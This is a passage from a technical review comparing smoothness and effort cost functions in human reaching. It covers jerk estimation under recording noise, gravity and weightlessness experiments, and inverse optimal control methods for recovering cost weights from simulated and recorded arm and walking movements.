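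The positions are much harder to tell apart than the costs. The least-torque curve minus the minimum-jerk curve is

3Ds²(1 − s)²(1 − 2s)

which is never more than 5.4% of the distance. In a 30-centimetre reach, the hand would be at most 16 millimetres from where the other model puts it, about 28% and 72% of the way through the movement. The speeds differ more clearly. If the reach lasts 0.65 seconds, they peak at 0.69 and 0.87 metres per second.

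In this example, the rate of change of torque is I times jerk, so minimum torque change and minimum jerk predict the same curve. One-joint data of this kind cannot distinguish them.

### Jerk in noisy recordings

Computing jerk doesn't require body masses, but it requires an extremely precise record of the motion. The true jerk of the 30-centimetre reach, if it follows the minimum-jerk curve, peaks at 60D/T³, or about 66 m/s³. Now suppose that each recorded position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and that the cameras take 100 samples a second. The simplest estimate of jerk from four successive positions is

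(x₃ − 3x₂ + 3x₁ − x₀)/Δt³

The errors combine to √(1 + 9 + 9 + 1) = 4.47 millimetres, and dividing by (0.01 s)³ gives a jerk error of about 4,500 m/s³. Squaring and summing the jerk enlarges the error further, so the estimated squared-jerk cost is more than 20,000 times too large. Faster cameras make the error worse with this formula, because doubling the sampling rate multiplies the spurious jerk by eight.

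The same noise distorts acceleration less than jerk, but it still produces spurious accelerations of about 24 m/s², compared with a true peak of 4.1 m/s², so inverse dynamics on the raw record would give useless torques. Torque change depends on the third derivative of position, so noise affects it as badly as jerk.

Analysts therefore apply a low-pass filter, which keeps slow fluctuations and suppresses fast ones. Gaveau, Berret and colleagues (2016) recorded vertical arm movements at 120 samples a second and filtered the recordings at 10 hertz (*Direction-dependent arm kinematics reveal optimal integration of gravity cues*). Wong and colleagues filtered hand velocity at 12 hertz. Filtering is effective because differentiating three times multiplies a fluctuation of frequency f by (2πf)³, which amplifies noise at 10 hertz a thousand times as much as noise at 1 hertz.

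In the example, an ideal filter that discarded everything above 10 hertz would reduce the spurious jerk to about 42 m/s³, which is still more than the true root-mean-square jerk of 29 m/s³. A cut-off of 5 hertz would reduce the spurious jerk to about 4 m/s³.

Such a filter also removes parts of the movement. The least-torque curve begins with a sudden acceleration of 4.3 m/s², and a 5-hertz filter would spread this jump over nearly a tenth of a second, making the movement look more like a minimum-jerk reach. Tremor, quick corrections and the impact of a finger on a target also contain fast components. A jerk score therefore depends on the filter as well as the person, and scores from two laboratories are comparable only if the recording and filtering match.

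An observer can avoid most of this by comparing whole predicted movements with the recorded positions. A 16-millimetre difference in position is easy to detect despite 1 millimetre of noise. The time and height of the speed peak are also far more reliable than any estimate of jerk.

### Where jerk tracks effort

When one person makes the same unloaded movement at different speeds, jerk and effort both rise with speed. Halving the duration without changing the shape of the speed curve multiplies squared jerk by 32, squared torque by 8 and absolute work by 4. Jerk therefore ranks the movements correctly by effort but greatly exaggerates the extra effort of the faster ones, so no single conversion factor turns one cost into the other.

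The relation between smoothness and effort breaks down when a posture takes effort to hold. With the anthropometric masses in Muramatsu and colleagues (1.82 kilograms for the upper arm and 1.43 for the forearm), holding a straight arm out horizontally takes about 7.6 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder. Swinging the same arm sideways on a frictionless support, so that the hand covers 30 centimetres in 0.65 seconds, takes a root-mean-square torque of about 1.4 newton-metres. Squared torque therefore builds up about 30 times as fast in the motionless arm, even though its jerk is zero. Jerk is also zero when someone pushes as hard as possible against a wall.

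A hand-jerk cost also leaves out added mass, but this doesn't always make its predictions wrong. If a bracelet doubles the inertia of a single joint, it quadruples the squared torque of every movement of a given duration. The movements keep the same ranking, so the speed curve that minimises squared torque doesn't change. People who practise with a load often return to their usual bell-shaped speed curve, and for a load of this kind, this fits either cost. Under an effort cost, the load could still change the duration people choose.

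A viscous load, which resists motion in proportion to speed, would be more informative. If its coefficient is B, the squared torque gains a term B²∫ẋ² dt, and the speed curve that minimizes it becomes flatter, whereas minimum jerk predicts no change. Gravity can also make the two costs predict different movements, and it acts on every unsupported arm.

### Reaching up, down and without gravity

Gaveau and colleagues asked 15 people to swing a straight arm through 45 degrees from the horizontal towards 17 targets, some above the starting position and some below. Each person made 12 movements in every direction, and each movement took about 0.4 seconds. The researchers measured the symmetry ratio, which is the time spent speeding up divided by the total time. The minimum-jerk model predicts a ratio of 0.5 for every target.

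Gravity can brake an arm on its way up and accelerate it on its way down. A person who wants to save muscular work should use both effects, so upward movements should reach their top speed early and downward movements late. Researchers compared this prediction with that of a mixed cost, absolute work plus a weight α times squared jerk.

The recorded ratios followed this pattern. They rose and fell with the work gravity did on the arm, with an average correlation of 0.84 within individuals, and did not depend on the movement's duration. In the simulations, a larger α weakened the effect, so the work term was responsible for it. The simulated torque-change and minimum-variance models predicted nearly the same ratio in all directions. In *The Inactivation Principle*, an earlier work-based model also gave realistic finger paths for two-joint reaches in a vertical plane. Torque-change and force-change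 models missed the curvature of these paths when they included the torques that hold the arm up.

Gaveau and colleagues conclude that people minimise effort, but their result favours one kind of effort term. Suppose that gravity exerts a constant torque G, an approximation under which their own model still gives almost the same asymmetry. The squared-torque cost is then

∫(Iq̈ + G)² dt = I²∫q̈² dt + 2IG∫q̈ dt + G²T

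The middle term is zero because the arm starts and ends at rest, and the last term is the same for every movement of duration T. Squared torque therefore predicts a symmetrical speed curve for both upward and downward movements. G actually changes with posture, which could cause a small asymmetry, but a strong asymmetry is evidence for a cost closer to absolute work.

The muscles themselves could also have caused the asymmetry, since different muscles lift and lower the arm and a muscle behaves differently when it lengthens under load. To test this, the researchers took 11 people on an aircraft that flew in arcs with periods of near weightlessness. Without gravity, the asymmetry should have persisted if it came from the nerve cells that drive the muscles, and disappeared at once if it came from the difference between lengthening and shortening under load. It persisted through the first two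 arcs and was no longer detectable by the third, after about 30 movements. This gradual change suggests that people were still planning their movements for normal gravity at first and slowly adjusted to weightlessness.

The flights show that inferring effort always requires an assumption about what forces the person expected, which may differ from the forces that were present. Gaveau and colleagues kept α fixed and fitted the expected strength of gravity, which fell from arc to arc. A growing preference for smoothness, represented by a higher α, would also have reduced the asymmetry. Relearning gravity is the more natural explanation, but the movements alone don't rule out a change in preference.

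### Three explanations of smoothness

Smoothness may be a goal in itself, since minimum jerk describes many unloaded horizontal reaches without any fitted weights. Harris and Wolpert objected that nobody had explained why the nervous system should minimise jerk, or how it could compute jerk and add it up over a movement. The gravity experiments are evidence against smoothness as the only goal, but it could still be one of several. The mixed cost of Gaveau and colleagues produces realistic movements only if it includes a jerk term, and Berret and colleagues likewise argue for a composite cost in reaching to a bar.

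Smoothness may instead be a by-product of saving energy. Wong and colleagues add a penalty for rapid changes in muscle force to mechanical work, and set the size of that penalty from oxygen measurements during rhythmic arm movements. Minimizing the sum predicts a bell-shaped speed curve for a single 30-centimetre reach. When they add 25 joules for every second the movement lasts, the model also predicts that longer reaches take more time, roughly as they do in people.

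The predicted speed curve has a correlation of 0.99 with the recorded one, but a high correlation with a bell-shaped curve rules out very few cost functions. Squared torque change scores 0.98 in the same comparison. In the one-joint example, the least-torque and minimum-jerk speed curves correlate at 0.976, despite the 43% difference in squared torque.

The remaining interpretation is that smoothness is a by-product of accuracy. Its advantage is that people can see where their hand lands and learn from their misses, without having to sense jerk or torque. Wong and colleagues accept that their energy cost and the minimum-variance model make similar predictions for reaches between two points. They suggest that accuracy may matter most in fast, precise movements, and energy in slower ones.

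Timing that varies with direction appears to be evidence against the accuracy explanation, but this conclusion depends on how noise enters the model. In the main accuracy model of Gaveau and colleagues, noise grows with the rate at which torque changes, so holding the arm up steadily adds none. If noise grew with the torque itself, lifting against gravity would make the hand less accurate, and the best movement could depend on direction. However, they also repeated the simulation with muscle dynamics and again found no effect of direction.

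Changing the target's size makes it easier to tell whether a person moves smoothly for accuracy or to save energy. A wider target makes a miss less likely but doesn't change the arm's mechanics, so a person who moves smoothly for accuracy can reach faster and less carefully, while one who does so only to save energy has no reason to change.

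## Tests on simulated movements whose true cost is known

A researcher who fits an effort weight (how much a person minds effort) to a recorded reach can compare the predicted reach with the recording, but cannot compare the fitted weight with the true one, which is unknown. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true weights, computes the best movement under them, adds measurement noise, and then tries to recover the weights from the noisy movement. The researcher can then measure how far the fitted movement is from the true one, and how far the fitted weights are from the true ones.

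Costs are easier to infer from simulated movements than from those of real people. The simulated person moves optimally, and unless the researcher deliberately introduces a mistake, the fitting model has the right body masses, the right task, and a list of candidate costs that includes the true ones. A method that fails in simulation is therefore unlikely to do better on people, and even one that works may fail on them.

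### From a recorded movement to a set of weights

The most direct approach is the bilevel method, which nests one search inside another. The researcher guesses the weights, and an inner search finds the best movement under that guess. An outer search compares this movement with the recording, usually by the root-mean-square difference in joint angles, and adjusts the weights. This repeats until the difference stops shrinking. The method is slow because each new guess requires solving a complete movement problem.

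The optimality-residual method skips the inner search. If a movement is the best one, no small permissible change to it can lower the cost. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions express this requirement as equations. The researcher puts the recorded movement into the equations and chooses the weights that come closest to satisfying them. When the total cost is a weighted sum, the equations are linear in the weights, so a computer can solve them almost instantly.

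Take the hand from the one-variable model, at distance xₜ from its target at step t, with a cost of xₜ² for distance and r(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)² for the action. Setting the derivative of the total cost with respect to xₜ to zero gives

xₜ = r(xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁)

The bracket is the second difference, a discrete version of acceleration. If r = 90, the best reach shortens the remaining distance by 10% at each step, so a hand that starts 10 centimetres away is 9 centimetres away after one step and 8.1 after two. These distances satisfy the equation, since 90 × (8.1 − 18 + 10) = 9, and an observer with a perfect record could find r with one division.

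If each recorded position has an independent error of 1 millimetre, the error in the second difference is √6 times as large, or about 2.4 millimetres. The second difference itself is only 1 millimetre at the start of the reach and shrinks from there. With 50 recorded steps, the least-squares solution for r is typically about 1.2 instead of 90. But if the observer fixes the effort weight and solves for the weight on distance, the same data give an r of about 114, so the answer depends heavily on a choice that should only affect the units. Repeating the reach many times doesn't help, because the squared errors in the second difference add up and never cancel.

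The bilevel method is much more accurate on the same data. It compares the recorded positions with those predicted for each value of r, without differentiating anything, and its estimate is typically within 1 or 2 of the true value of 90.

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, combine the two ideas. Their solver searches for the weights and a movement at the same time, minimising the distance between that movement and the recording while requiring the movement to satisfy the optimality conditions exactly. The conditions therefore apply to a smooth fitted movement rather than the noisy recording. The solver also saves time by calculating how a small change in the weights would alter the best movement, instead of solving a new problem for every guess at the weights.

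One weakness of this single-level method is that a movement can satisfy the optimality conditions without being the best one, just as a curve can be level at a peak as well as in a valley. This didn't happen in the tests by Bečanović and colleagues, but they warn that it could in more complex problems. They also left out limits on torque and joint angle, which are harder to handle mathematically, arguing that people rarely move near these limits in ordinary tasks.

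### Five costs on a two-joint arm

The simulated arm consists of two uniform rods, each 1 metre long and weighing 1 kilogram. It starts almost straight down and has 1.2 seconds to reach a point 1.5 metres in front of the shoulder and 0.6 metres above it. The five candidate costs are the squares of joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and the rate of change of torque.

Some of these cost functions produce reaches that an observer could easily tell apart. An arm that minimises only squared torque first swings backwards, so that gravity helps it gather speed, and keeps its mass close to the vertical line through the shoulder. An arm that minimises only hand velocity moves its hand in a straight line.

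The test uses only joint angles as data, but the fitting model includes the arm's masses and lengths and calculates torque from the motion by inverse dynamics. The test therefore shows whether an observer can recover the weights on net torque when the body is fully specified. It provides no evidence about muscle forces or co-contraction.

Bečanović and colleagues simulated one reach and added random errors to the joint angles, with a standard deviation from 0.1° to 10° for each joint. They started each fit from random weights. The error in the fitted trajectory grew in proportion to the noise, and the weights were badly wrong at only a few noise levels. The single-level method took 0.549 seconds on average, compared with 8.240 seconds for the bilevel method.

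They contrast this with a test of the residual method by Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022), who also used a planar arm with two joints. By their account, noise of only 0.1° produced large errors in both the weights and the movement. Motion capture is much less precise than that. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions for Inverse Optimal Control*, point out that hip angles recorded during walking can be wrong by several degrees. Many studies of human movement have nevertheless used the residual method, and few recomputed the movement from the fitted weights to check that it resembled the recording.

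At some noise levels in the 2024 test, the fitted weights were wrong even though they produced the right movement. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to correlated candidate costs, such as joint velocity and joint jerk, which rise or fall together when the movement changes. Shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the optimal movement, so even a little noise can determine which combination fits best.

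In the one-joint example, moving all the weight from squared torque to squared jerk shifts the hand by at most 16 millimetres in a 30-centimetre reach, so a method has to distinguish every combination of the two costs by differences no larger than that. Independent recording errors average out over a whole movement, but errors from a marker that slides a few millimetres over the skin or from a slightly wrong forearm length do not.

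Bečanović and colleagues expect that fitting several movements together would reduce the problem. They tested only one reach with one set of true weights, so their results can't show how often correlated costs would mislead an observer in other tasks.

### A walking model with deliberate mistakes

Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2019), in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, tested what happens when the model used for fitting is wrong. Their simulated walker moves in a vertical plane and has a torso, two thighs, two shanks, and motors at the hips and knees. The true cost combined squared hip torque, squared knee torque and the squared rate of change of torque. They simulated one optimal step under each of four sets of weights, one with equal weights and three that each emphasised a different term.

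The weights strongly affected the gait. When the researchers raised the weight on hip torque, the squared hip torque over a step fell from 0.0975 to 0.0360 (in units scaled to body size), and the squared knee torque rose from 0.0809 to 0.204. Because the walker shifted torque from its hips to its knees, an observer has a good chance of distinguishing the two costs.

The fitting procedure first generates random variations on the observed step and turns them into physically possible steps. It then looks for weights that give the observed step a lower cost than all these alternatives. Next it computes the best step under those weights, adds this step to the alternatives, and looks for better weights. After up to 25 rounds, it returns the weights from the round whose best step was closest to the observed one. The comparison includes joint torques as well as positions and velocities, so the test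 is somewhat easier than one that uses states alone.

| Condition | Error in the weights | Error in the movement |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | Below 1% on average | Small |
| Random noise, 5% of each signal's size | Smallest of the flawed conditions | Largest of all |
| Each leg segment 10% too heavy | Moderate; main cost identified | About ten times as large as with no mistake |
| Walking speed 10% too high | Moderate; main cost identified | About ten times as large as with no mistake |
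| Three irrelevant costs added to the list | Largest | About as small as with no mistake |

The three distractors, costs that played no part in producing the step, penalised the torso's angle, the height of the swinging foot, and steps that differed from a set length. When the true weights were equal, the fit gave the distractors a substantial share of the weight. Earlier rounds had come close to the true weights, but the procedure selected a later combination of true costs and distractors because it matched the step slightly better.

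The wrong-mass and wrong-speed conditions had a similar problem. The weights moved towards their true values over the rounds, but in the worst cases the procedure returned the weights from an earlier round whose step happened to fit better. If the body model is wrong, the true weights no longer produce the observed movement, and the best-fitting weights may compensate for the error.

Rebula and colleagues regard the method as fairly robust to wrong masses, but their choice of costs probably helped. All three true costs are squares of torque or of its rate of change, so if an overestimated leg mass inflates every torque by the same factor, the ratios between the weights stay the same. If the costs also included a kinematic one such as jerk, the inflated torques would lower the fitted effort weight relative to the jerk weight.

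A constraint that the model omits can also look like a preference. A straight human knee can bear load through bone and ligament, with little muscular effort. Rebula and colleagues therefore let the locked knee resist further extension without penalty. Otherwise, a fitting model would penalize torque that muscles don't have to produce, and might attribute the straight knee to a preference for that posture. Conversely, a model with a constraint that the real task lacks can't reproduce some of what the person did by choice.

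The researchers did not test what happens when a true cost is missing from the list, but they warn that the procedure can only return combinations of the costs it starts with. A missing cost can cause a serious error in the one-variable model, where effort and a dislike of moving fast can be the same function of the motion. If a person has a weight of 1 on each, an observer who lists only effort gets a perfect fit but an effort weight of 2 instead of 1.

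### Treating the controls as hidden

The methods above assume that the underlying movement is exactly optimal and treat any deviation as measurement error or a fault in the model. Real reaches vary between attempts because muscles and senses are noisy, and people correct their errors as they move. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, Matthias Schultheis, Dominik Straub and Constantin Rothkopf build this variability into the model of the person. They assume that the hand's motion includes noise that grows with the control signal, that the person perceives the hand imperfectly, and that the researcher sees only the resulting states.

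Their method assigns a likelihood to each candidate set of weights, meaning the probability density of the recorded states under those weights. The computation runs as follows:

1. For the candidate weights, compute the best rule for turning the person's estimate of the state into a control signal, and the best rule for updating that estimate from noisy perception.
2. Describe what the person might currently believe about the hand's position and velocity by a probability distribution.
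3. Combine this distribution with the control rule and the arm's dynamics to predict a distribution for the next state. This averages over all the control signals that the person might have sent.
4. Read off the probability density of the state that the researcher actually recorded.
5. Use the recorded state to revise the distribution over the person's beliefs, and go on to the next time step.

Multiplying the densities from step 4 gives the likelihood of the whole reach, and the researcher chooses the weights that maximize it. When noise depends on the control signal, the exact distributions are too complicated to compute, so the method replaces each with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This approximation was very close in simulations of 10,000 reaches.

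The method doesn't need a record of the controls, but it does need a lot of other information. In their tests, Schultheis and colleagues supplied the arm's dynamics, the strength of every source of noise, and the form of the cost function. Only three weights were unknown: r for control effort, v for the hand's final velocity, and f for its final force. In principle, the method can also estimate other quantities, such as the noise.

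For a single-joint reach, they simulated 100 movements per fit across a wide range of true weights. The root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the weight was 0.024 for r, 0.021 for v and 0.031 for f, which corresponds to errors of a few per cent. More movements improved the estimates. In one setting, the rate of improvement implied that ten times as many reaches would reduce the error about sixfold.

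The estimates were much less accurate when the model of the noise was wrong. When the researchers fitted the same data with a model that omitted the control-dependent noise, the average error rose from 0.027 to 1.766. If these are errors in natural logarithms, a typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about six. When the researchers instead replaced the control-dependent noise with constant noise of the same average size, the error was 0.702, or a factor of about two.

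The one-variable model suggests why. If the noise's standard deviation is 32% of the action, even a person who doesn't mind effort should cover only 91% of the remaining distance at each step. An observer who assumes constant noise can explain the 9% shortfall only by an effort cost, so they infer an effort weight of 0.11 when the true value is zero.

When the simulated observer recorded only positions and had to infer velocity and force as well, the errors rose to 0.040 for r, 0.11 for v and 0.26 for f. The effort weight, r, was the least affected, possibly because effort influences the whole reach, whereas the other two costs apply only at its end. Despite the larger errors in v and f, the fitted weights produced almost the same distribution of positions as the true ones. The researchers suspect that different weights in this model lead to nearly identical movements.

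They also generated 2,000 random control problems with two control signals, each with its own effort weight. Their estimates of both weights were generally close to the true values. This agrees with the theory for noise-free movements, in which separate effort weights can be inferred from states if different actions have different effects. The tests didn't include an arm with many muscles per joint, which doesn't meet that condition.

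In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) extend the method to systems with nonlinear dynamics, such as an arm with two joints. They replace the dynamics near each recorded state with a linear approximation. This requires a rough guess at the control signals, which they obtain by finding the controls that best explain each transition, assuming no noise. They use the guess only for the approximation and still treat the controls as unobserved in the likelihood.

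The tests covered four tasks, each with 100 sets of parameters and 50 simulated movements per set. The unknowns were the control cost, the cost of final velocity, and the strength of the motor and perceptual noise. The baseline was a maximum-entropy method that treats the guessed controls as real observations and does not model imperfect perception.

| Task | Median relative error, hidden controls | Median relative error, comparison method |
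|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

These figures appear to combine the errors for all four parameters. The comparison method was especially poor at estimating noise, so the table probably overstates how much worse it is at estimating the control cost. An error of 0.11 is larger than the few per cent in the single-joint test, but in this test the noise levels were also unknown.

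Another simulation by Straub and colleagues involves an agent that sees its own position more clearly near a light. Even an agent with no preference for light does best by going to the light first and then to the target. In the example they show, the comparison method attributes this detour to a preference for the lit side of the room, while their method correctly attributes it to poor vision elsewhere. The difference was less clear over 100 further sets of parameters. The two methods estimated the preference for light about equally well, and the comparison method located the target more accurately, but only their method could estimate how uncertain the agent's vision was.

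A similar confusion could affect estimates of effort. A person who takes a longer path to see better would seem not to mind the extra effort if the model left out the benefit of seeing.

### From a good fit to the true weights

Schultheis and colleagues also applied their method to real reaches by a rhesus monkey from a central point to a target on the right, using a recording that contained only positions. Reaches simulated with the fitted weights looked much like the real ones, which the researchers present as support for the method. The similarity is good evidence that the model can describe the reaches. It is only weak evidence for the particular weights, because the monkey's true weights are unknown and, in the researchers' position-only simulations, weights with substantial errors produced nearly the same movements.

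Bečanović and colleagues (2022) explain more precisely what a good fit establishes. Each combination of weights has its own best movement. If the recording is far from all of these movements, no weights can explain it and the researcher should change the list of costs. Finding the nearest of these movements is hard, but for some kinds of cost a computer can calculate a lower bound on its distance from the recording. If this bound exceeds the measurement error, the researcher can reject the list without finding the best weights.

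A short distance is less informative, because different weights can have the same best movement. Suppose that a person can vary only the height of the hand halfway through a reach. Cost A is lowest at 0 centimetres, cost B at 4 and squared torque at 10, and each rises with the square of the hand's distance from that height. The best height is then the weighted average of these three heights. A height of 4 centimetres is therefore best both for a person who puts all the weight on B and for one who puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on squared torque.

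Adding costs to the list makes this worse. A new cost can always be given a weight of zero, so the best fit never gets worse as the list grows, and more combinations of weights may achieve it. Choosing between lists by how closely they match the movement therefore favours long ones, as the distractors in the walking test show.

A researcher can check how firmly the data determine an effort weight by fixing it at a series of values, refitting the other weights each time, and comparing the fits. If the fit worsens quickly on both sides of the best value, the data determine the weight well, provided the body model and the list of costs are right. They don't determine it if the fit is equally good with no effort term and with a large one. To check for errors in the list, Rebula and colleagues suggest leaving out one cost at a time and seeing whether the remaining weights still agree across tasks.

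A poorly determined weight has little effect on predictions of similar reaches, because all the well-fitting combinations predict nearly the same movement, but it matters when conditions change. In the height example, suppose that a heavy bracelet lowers the height that minimizes squared torque from 10 centimetres to 5 and leaves the other two costs unchanged. The person who cares only about B would still raise the hand to 4 centimetres, while the person with a weight of 0.4 on torque would raise it to 2.

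## Costs fitted to recorded human movement

Researchers judge a cost fitted to recordings of real people by how closely it reproduces the recorded movement. This works only if different costs predict visibly different movements, and they often don't when a person reaches to a fixed point.

### Reaching to a bar

Berret and colleagues enlarged the differences by replacing the fixed point with a vertical bar, 2.5 metres tall and placed at 85% of arm's length from the shoulder. Their 20 participants looked at the bar, closed their eyes and touched it at any height they liked in one quick movement. Two light sticks kept the wrist straight, so only the shoulder and elbow moved. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000 movements.

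A point target fixes the final posture of a two-joint arm, so the costs can differ only in the route they predict. With a bar, they can also differ in the height at which the hand touches it. Suppose the upper arm and forearm are each 30 centimetres long and the bar stands 51 centimetres in front of the shoulder. The person starts with the upper arm hanging down and the forearm pointing forward, so the hand is 30 centimetres below the shoulder. A person who minimises hand jerk moves the hand straight forward and touches the bar at that height.

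A person who minimises joint jerk or joint acceleration touches the bar at a different point. For a reach of fixed duration, either cost is proportional to the sum of the squared changes in the two joint angles. To reach the bar with the smallest sum, the person raises the upper arm by about 47° and opens the elbow by about 32°, which puts the hand only 12 centimetres below the shoulder. The two predictions are 18 centimetres apart, far more than the errors of a motion-capture system.

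Of the 20 participants, 18 kept returning to a preferred region of the bar instead of touching it all over, so there was a typical height to explain. Participants reached downward from the first and fifth postures and upward from the other three. The hand's path usually curved above the straight line between its endpoints, but from the fourth posture it curved below the line.

The researchers tried eight candidate costs. Five were the squares of hand jerk, joint jerk, joint acceleration, torque and torque change. The others were absolute work, a geodesic cost (the length of a route, measured by the kinetic energy along it) and neural effort (the squared command from the motor neurons). For each person, they used the bilevel method to fit one set of weights to the average movements from all five postures. They measured error by combining the distance between the predicted and recorded hand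 paths with the difference in curvature.

On average, absolute work made up about 40% of the fitted total cost, and joint smoothness (acceleration and jerk together) about 35%. Neural effort and torque change contributed almost nothing. Fifteen of the 20 people clearly showed this combination of work and smoothness.

These percentages are shares of the total cost and depend on speed as well as preference. In the one-joint example without gravity, halving the duration multiplies work by 4 and squared acceleration by 8. If the two costs started with equal shares, work would fall to one third of their total even though the person's weights had not changed. The participants were told to move quickly, so the 40% figure applies to quick reaches.

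The fitting error averaged 3.6 centimetres across the 20 people and ranged from 1.7 to 6.5. The two erratic participants had errors of 6.1 and 6.2 centimetres, and their fitted costs gave no weight to work. Berret and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can pick out people who are not saving energy. But the largest error was for a third person, whose fitted cost did include work, so a poor fit doesn't identify such people reliably.

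To compare the candidates on equal terms, the researchers used the same hybrid cost for everyone, with a weight of 10 on work and 1 on squared joint acceleration.

| Cost | Average error in height on the bar | Shape of the predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| Joint acceleration or joint jerk | About 5 cm | Sags from two postures where people's paths bow upward |
| Work plus joint acceleration | About 8 cm | Close to the recorded shape |
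| Absolute work | About 11 cm | Bows upward too much from the same two postures |
| Neural effort | About 23 cm | Often heads in the wrong direction |

The evidence for including effort in the cost comes from the shape of the path. If only the final height mattered, a purely kinematic cost would fit best. But when the researchers fitted only the second and third postures, no combination of costs without work could produce the path's upward bow. This evidence is stronger for some participants than for others, because 5 of the 20 moved in nearly straight paths from the second posture and 10 did so from the third.

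Squared torque did worst on the hand's path, mainly because the movements that minimise it exploit gravity as much as possible. Berret and colleagues tested whether the neural-effort model failed because of the torque needed just to hold the arm up, but treating that torque separately did not help much. They also had two people reach to a horizontal bar in a horizontal plane, where gravity doesn't matter, and neural effort and torque change still fitted less well than work. The gravity experiments of Gaveau and colleagues also favour absolute work over squared torque, although Berret took part in both studies.

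The researchers tested the hybrid cost mostly on the reaches that had led them to propose it. They report that it also predicts reaches to fixed points accurately, but many costs do well on that task. In their simulations, the cost of the reach stays within 10% of the minimum along a stretch of the bar around the best height. A person satisfied with a nearly optimal reach could touch anywhere on that stretch, so the exact height is weaker evidence about the weights than it seems.

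### The same reaches with changing weights

In 2026, Mehrdad and colleagues reanalyzed the recordings of 15 of these people. They kept absolute work, the geodesic cost, joint acceleration, torque and torque change as candidate costs. They dropped hand jerk, joint jerk and neural effort, and added hand velocity and joint velocity. They also let the weights change during the reach, because a person may care about different things at the start and at the end.

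The weights could take new values every two samples. If the recordings kept their original rate of 100 samples a second, a 0.7-second reach has 35 sets of seven weights, or 245 weights for 140 joint angles. Berret and colleagues had used seven free weights to fit five average movements.

The researchers fitted one cost for each person in each posture, then one for each person across postures, and finally one for everybody. Joint acceleration dominated every fit. Its weight was high at the start and end of the reach and lower in the middle, where torque change made a smaller contribution. Absolute work had little influence.

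The main reported result is that changing weights reduce the error in joint angles by 27% compared with the fixed weights from the earlier study. The published figures don't support this for the single cost shared by everybody. The overall error listed for that cost is 11.17°, the same as the overall error for the person-specific costs and the error given elsewhere for the fifth posture alone. This looks like a copying mistake. The table shows the errors for each posture in degrees, with averages recalculated from the five rows.

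| Starting posture | Fixed weights | Changing weights, separate cost for each person and posture | Changing weights, one cost for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.16 | 8.51 | 7.83 |
| 2 | 11.95 | 7.47 | 11.17 |
| 3 | 20.21 | 12.11 | 18.04 |
| 4 | 14.56 | 9.43 | 10.86 |
| 5 | 15.45 | 11.17 | 14.77 |
| Average | 15.67 | 9.74 | 12.53 |

The shared cost therefore reduces the error by about 20%, and more than half of that improvement comes from the first posture. The error falls by less than one degree for the second and fifth postures.

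Fitting one cost to each person across all postures gives an average error of 12.51°, practically the same as the shared cost. Mehrdad and colleagues take the success of the shared cost as evidence that a single principle governs reaching. Fitting personal weights therefore brought no benefit, and the fits did not reveal any differences in how much these 15 people minded effort.

In the first posture, the shared cost does better than the costs fitted to each person in that posture. The shared weights were also available to the personal fits, so those fits should do at least as well on the reaches they were fitted to. Either the personal costs were overfitted to their three training reaches, or the search stopped before it found the best weights.

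### Why the same reaches gave different costs

Part of the answer is that weights free to change over time can imitate a cost that isn't on the list. Take one joint with constant inertia and no gravity, and suppose that the person minimises squared jerk with a constant weight. The observer's list contains squared acceleration but not jerk, and the observer lets the weight w vary over time. A movement minimises

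∫ w(t) q̈² dt

if the product w(t)q̈ rises or falls along a straight line. With s as the fraction of time elapsed, the acceleration of a minimum-jerk reach is proportional to s(1 − s)(1 − 2s). The weight

w = 1/[s(1 − s)]

turns the product into 1 − 2s, which is a straight line, so the observer gets a perfect fit with the wrong cost. This weight is 5.3 times as large 5% of the way through the reach as it is in the middle, and the end mirrors the start.

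Mehrdad and colleagues found this pattern too, with the weight on acceleration high at the start and end of the movement and low in the middle. They explain the high weight at the start by a wish to avoid abrupt commands, and at the end by the need to stop precisely. Their list of costs had no jerk term, though, and a constant weight on jerk could have produced the pattern instead. Their arm model has two joints and includes gravity, so the one-joint example doesn't prove that this happened. In that example, torque is proportional to acceleration, so a changing weight on squared torque would fit just as well.

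The extra weights might also be fitting noise. Mehrdad and colleagues had tested for this in a 2025 pilot with two of the 20 people. They learned the weights from ten of one person's reaches in each posture, then predicted that person's other ten reaches and the second person's 20. The errors, in degrees, were as follows.

| Sets of weights per reach | Training reaches | Same person's other reaches | Second person's reaches |
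|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The improvement holds for new reaches and for a new person, so the changing weights capture a real pattern. However, both tests used the same starting postures and the same bar, with separate weights learned for each posture. New reaches from a familiar posture look much like the old ones, so a cost that only encoded the average movement would also pass. A new posture or a loaded arm would be a harder test.

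The pilot also suggests that changing weights don't account for all of the improvement in 2026. With a single set of weights, the pilot's error was 10.4°, against 15.7° for the fixed weights in the 2026 comparison. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the pilot had only two people and fitted each posture separately. But the fixed weights in the 2026 comparison were fitted to hand paths, which puts them at a disadvantage when the error is measured in joint angles.

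The choice of error measure may also have hidden the role of work. Berret and colleagues scored the hand's path and its curvature, where the evidence for work lies. Mehrdad and colleagues scored joint angles and joint velocities together. A joint that turns by one radian in 0.7 seconds, with a bell-shaped speed curve, reaches about 2.7 radians per second. If they didn't rescale these units, a 10% error in peak speed would add about seven times as much to the squared error as a 10% error in the angle, so timing would count for more than the shape of the path.

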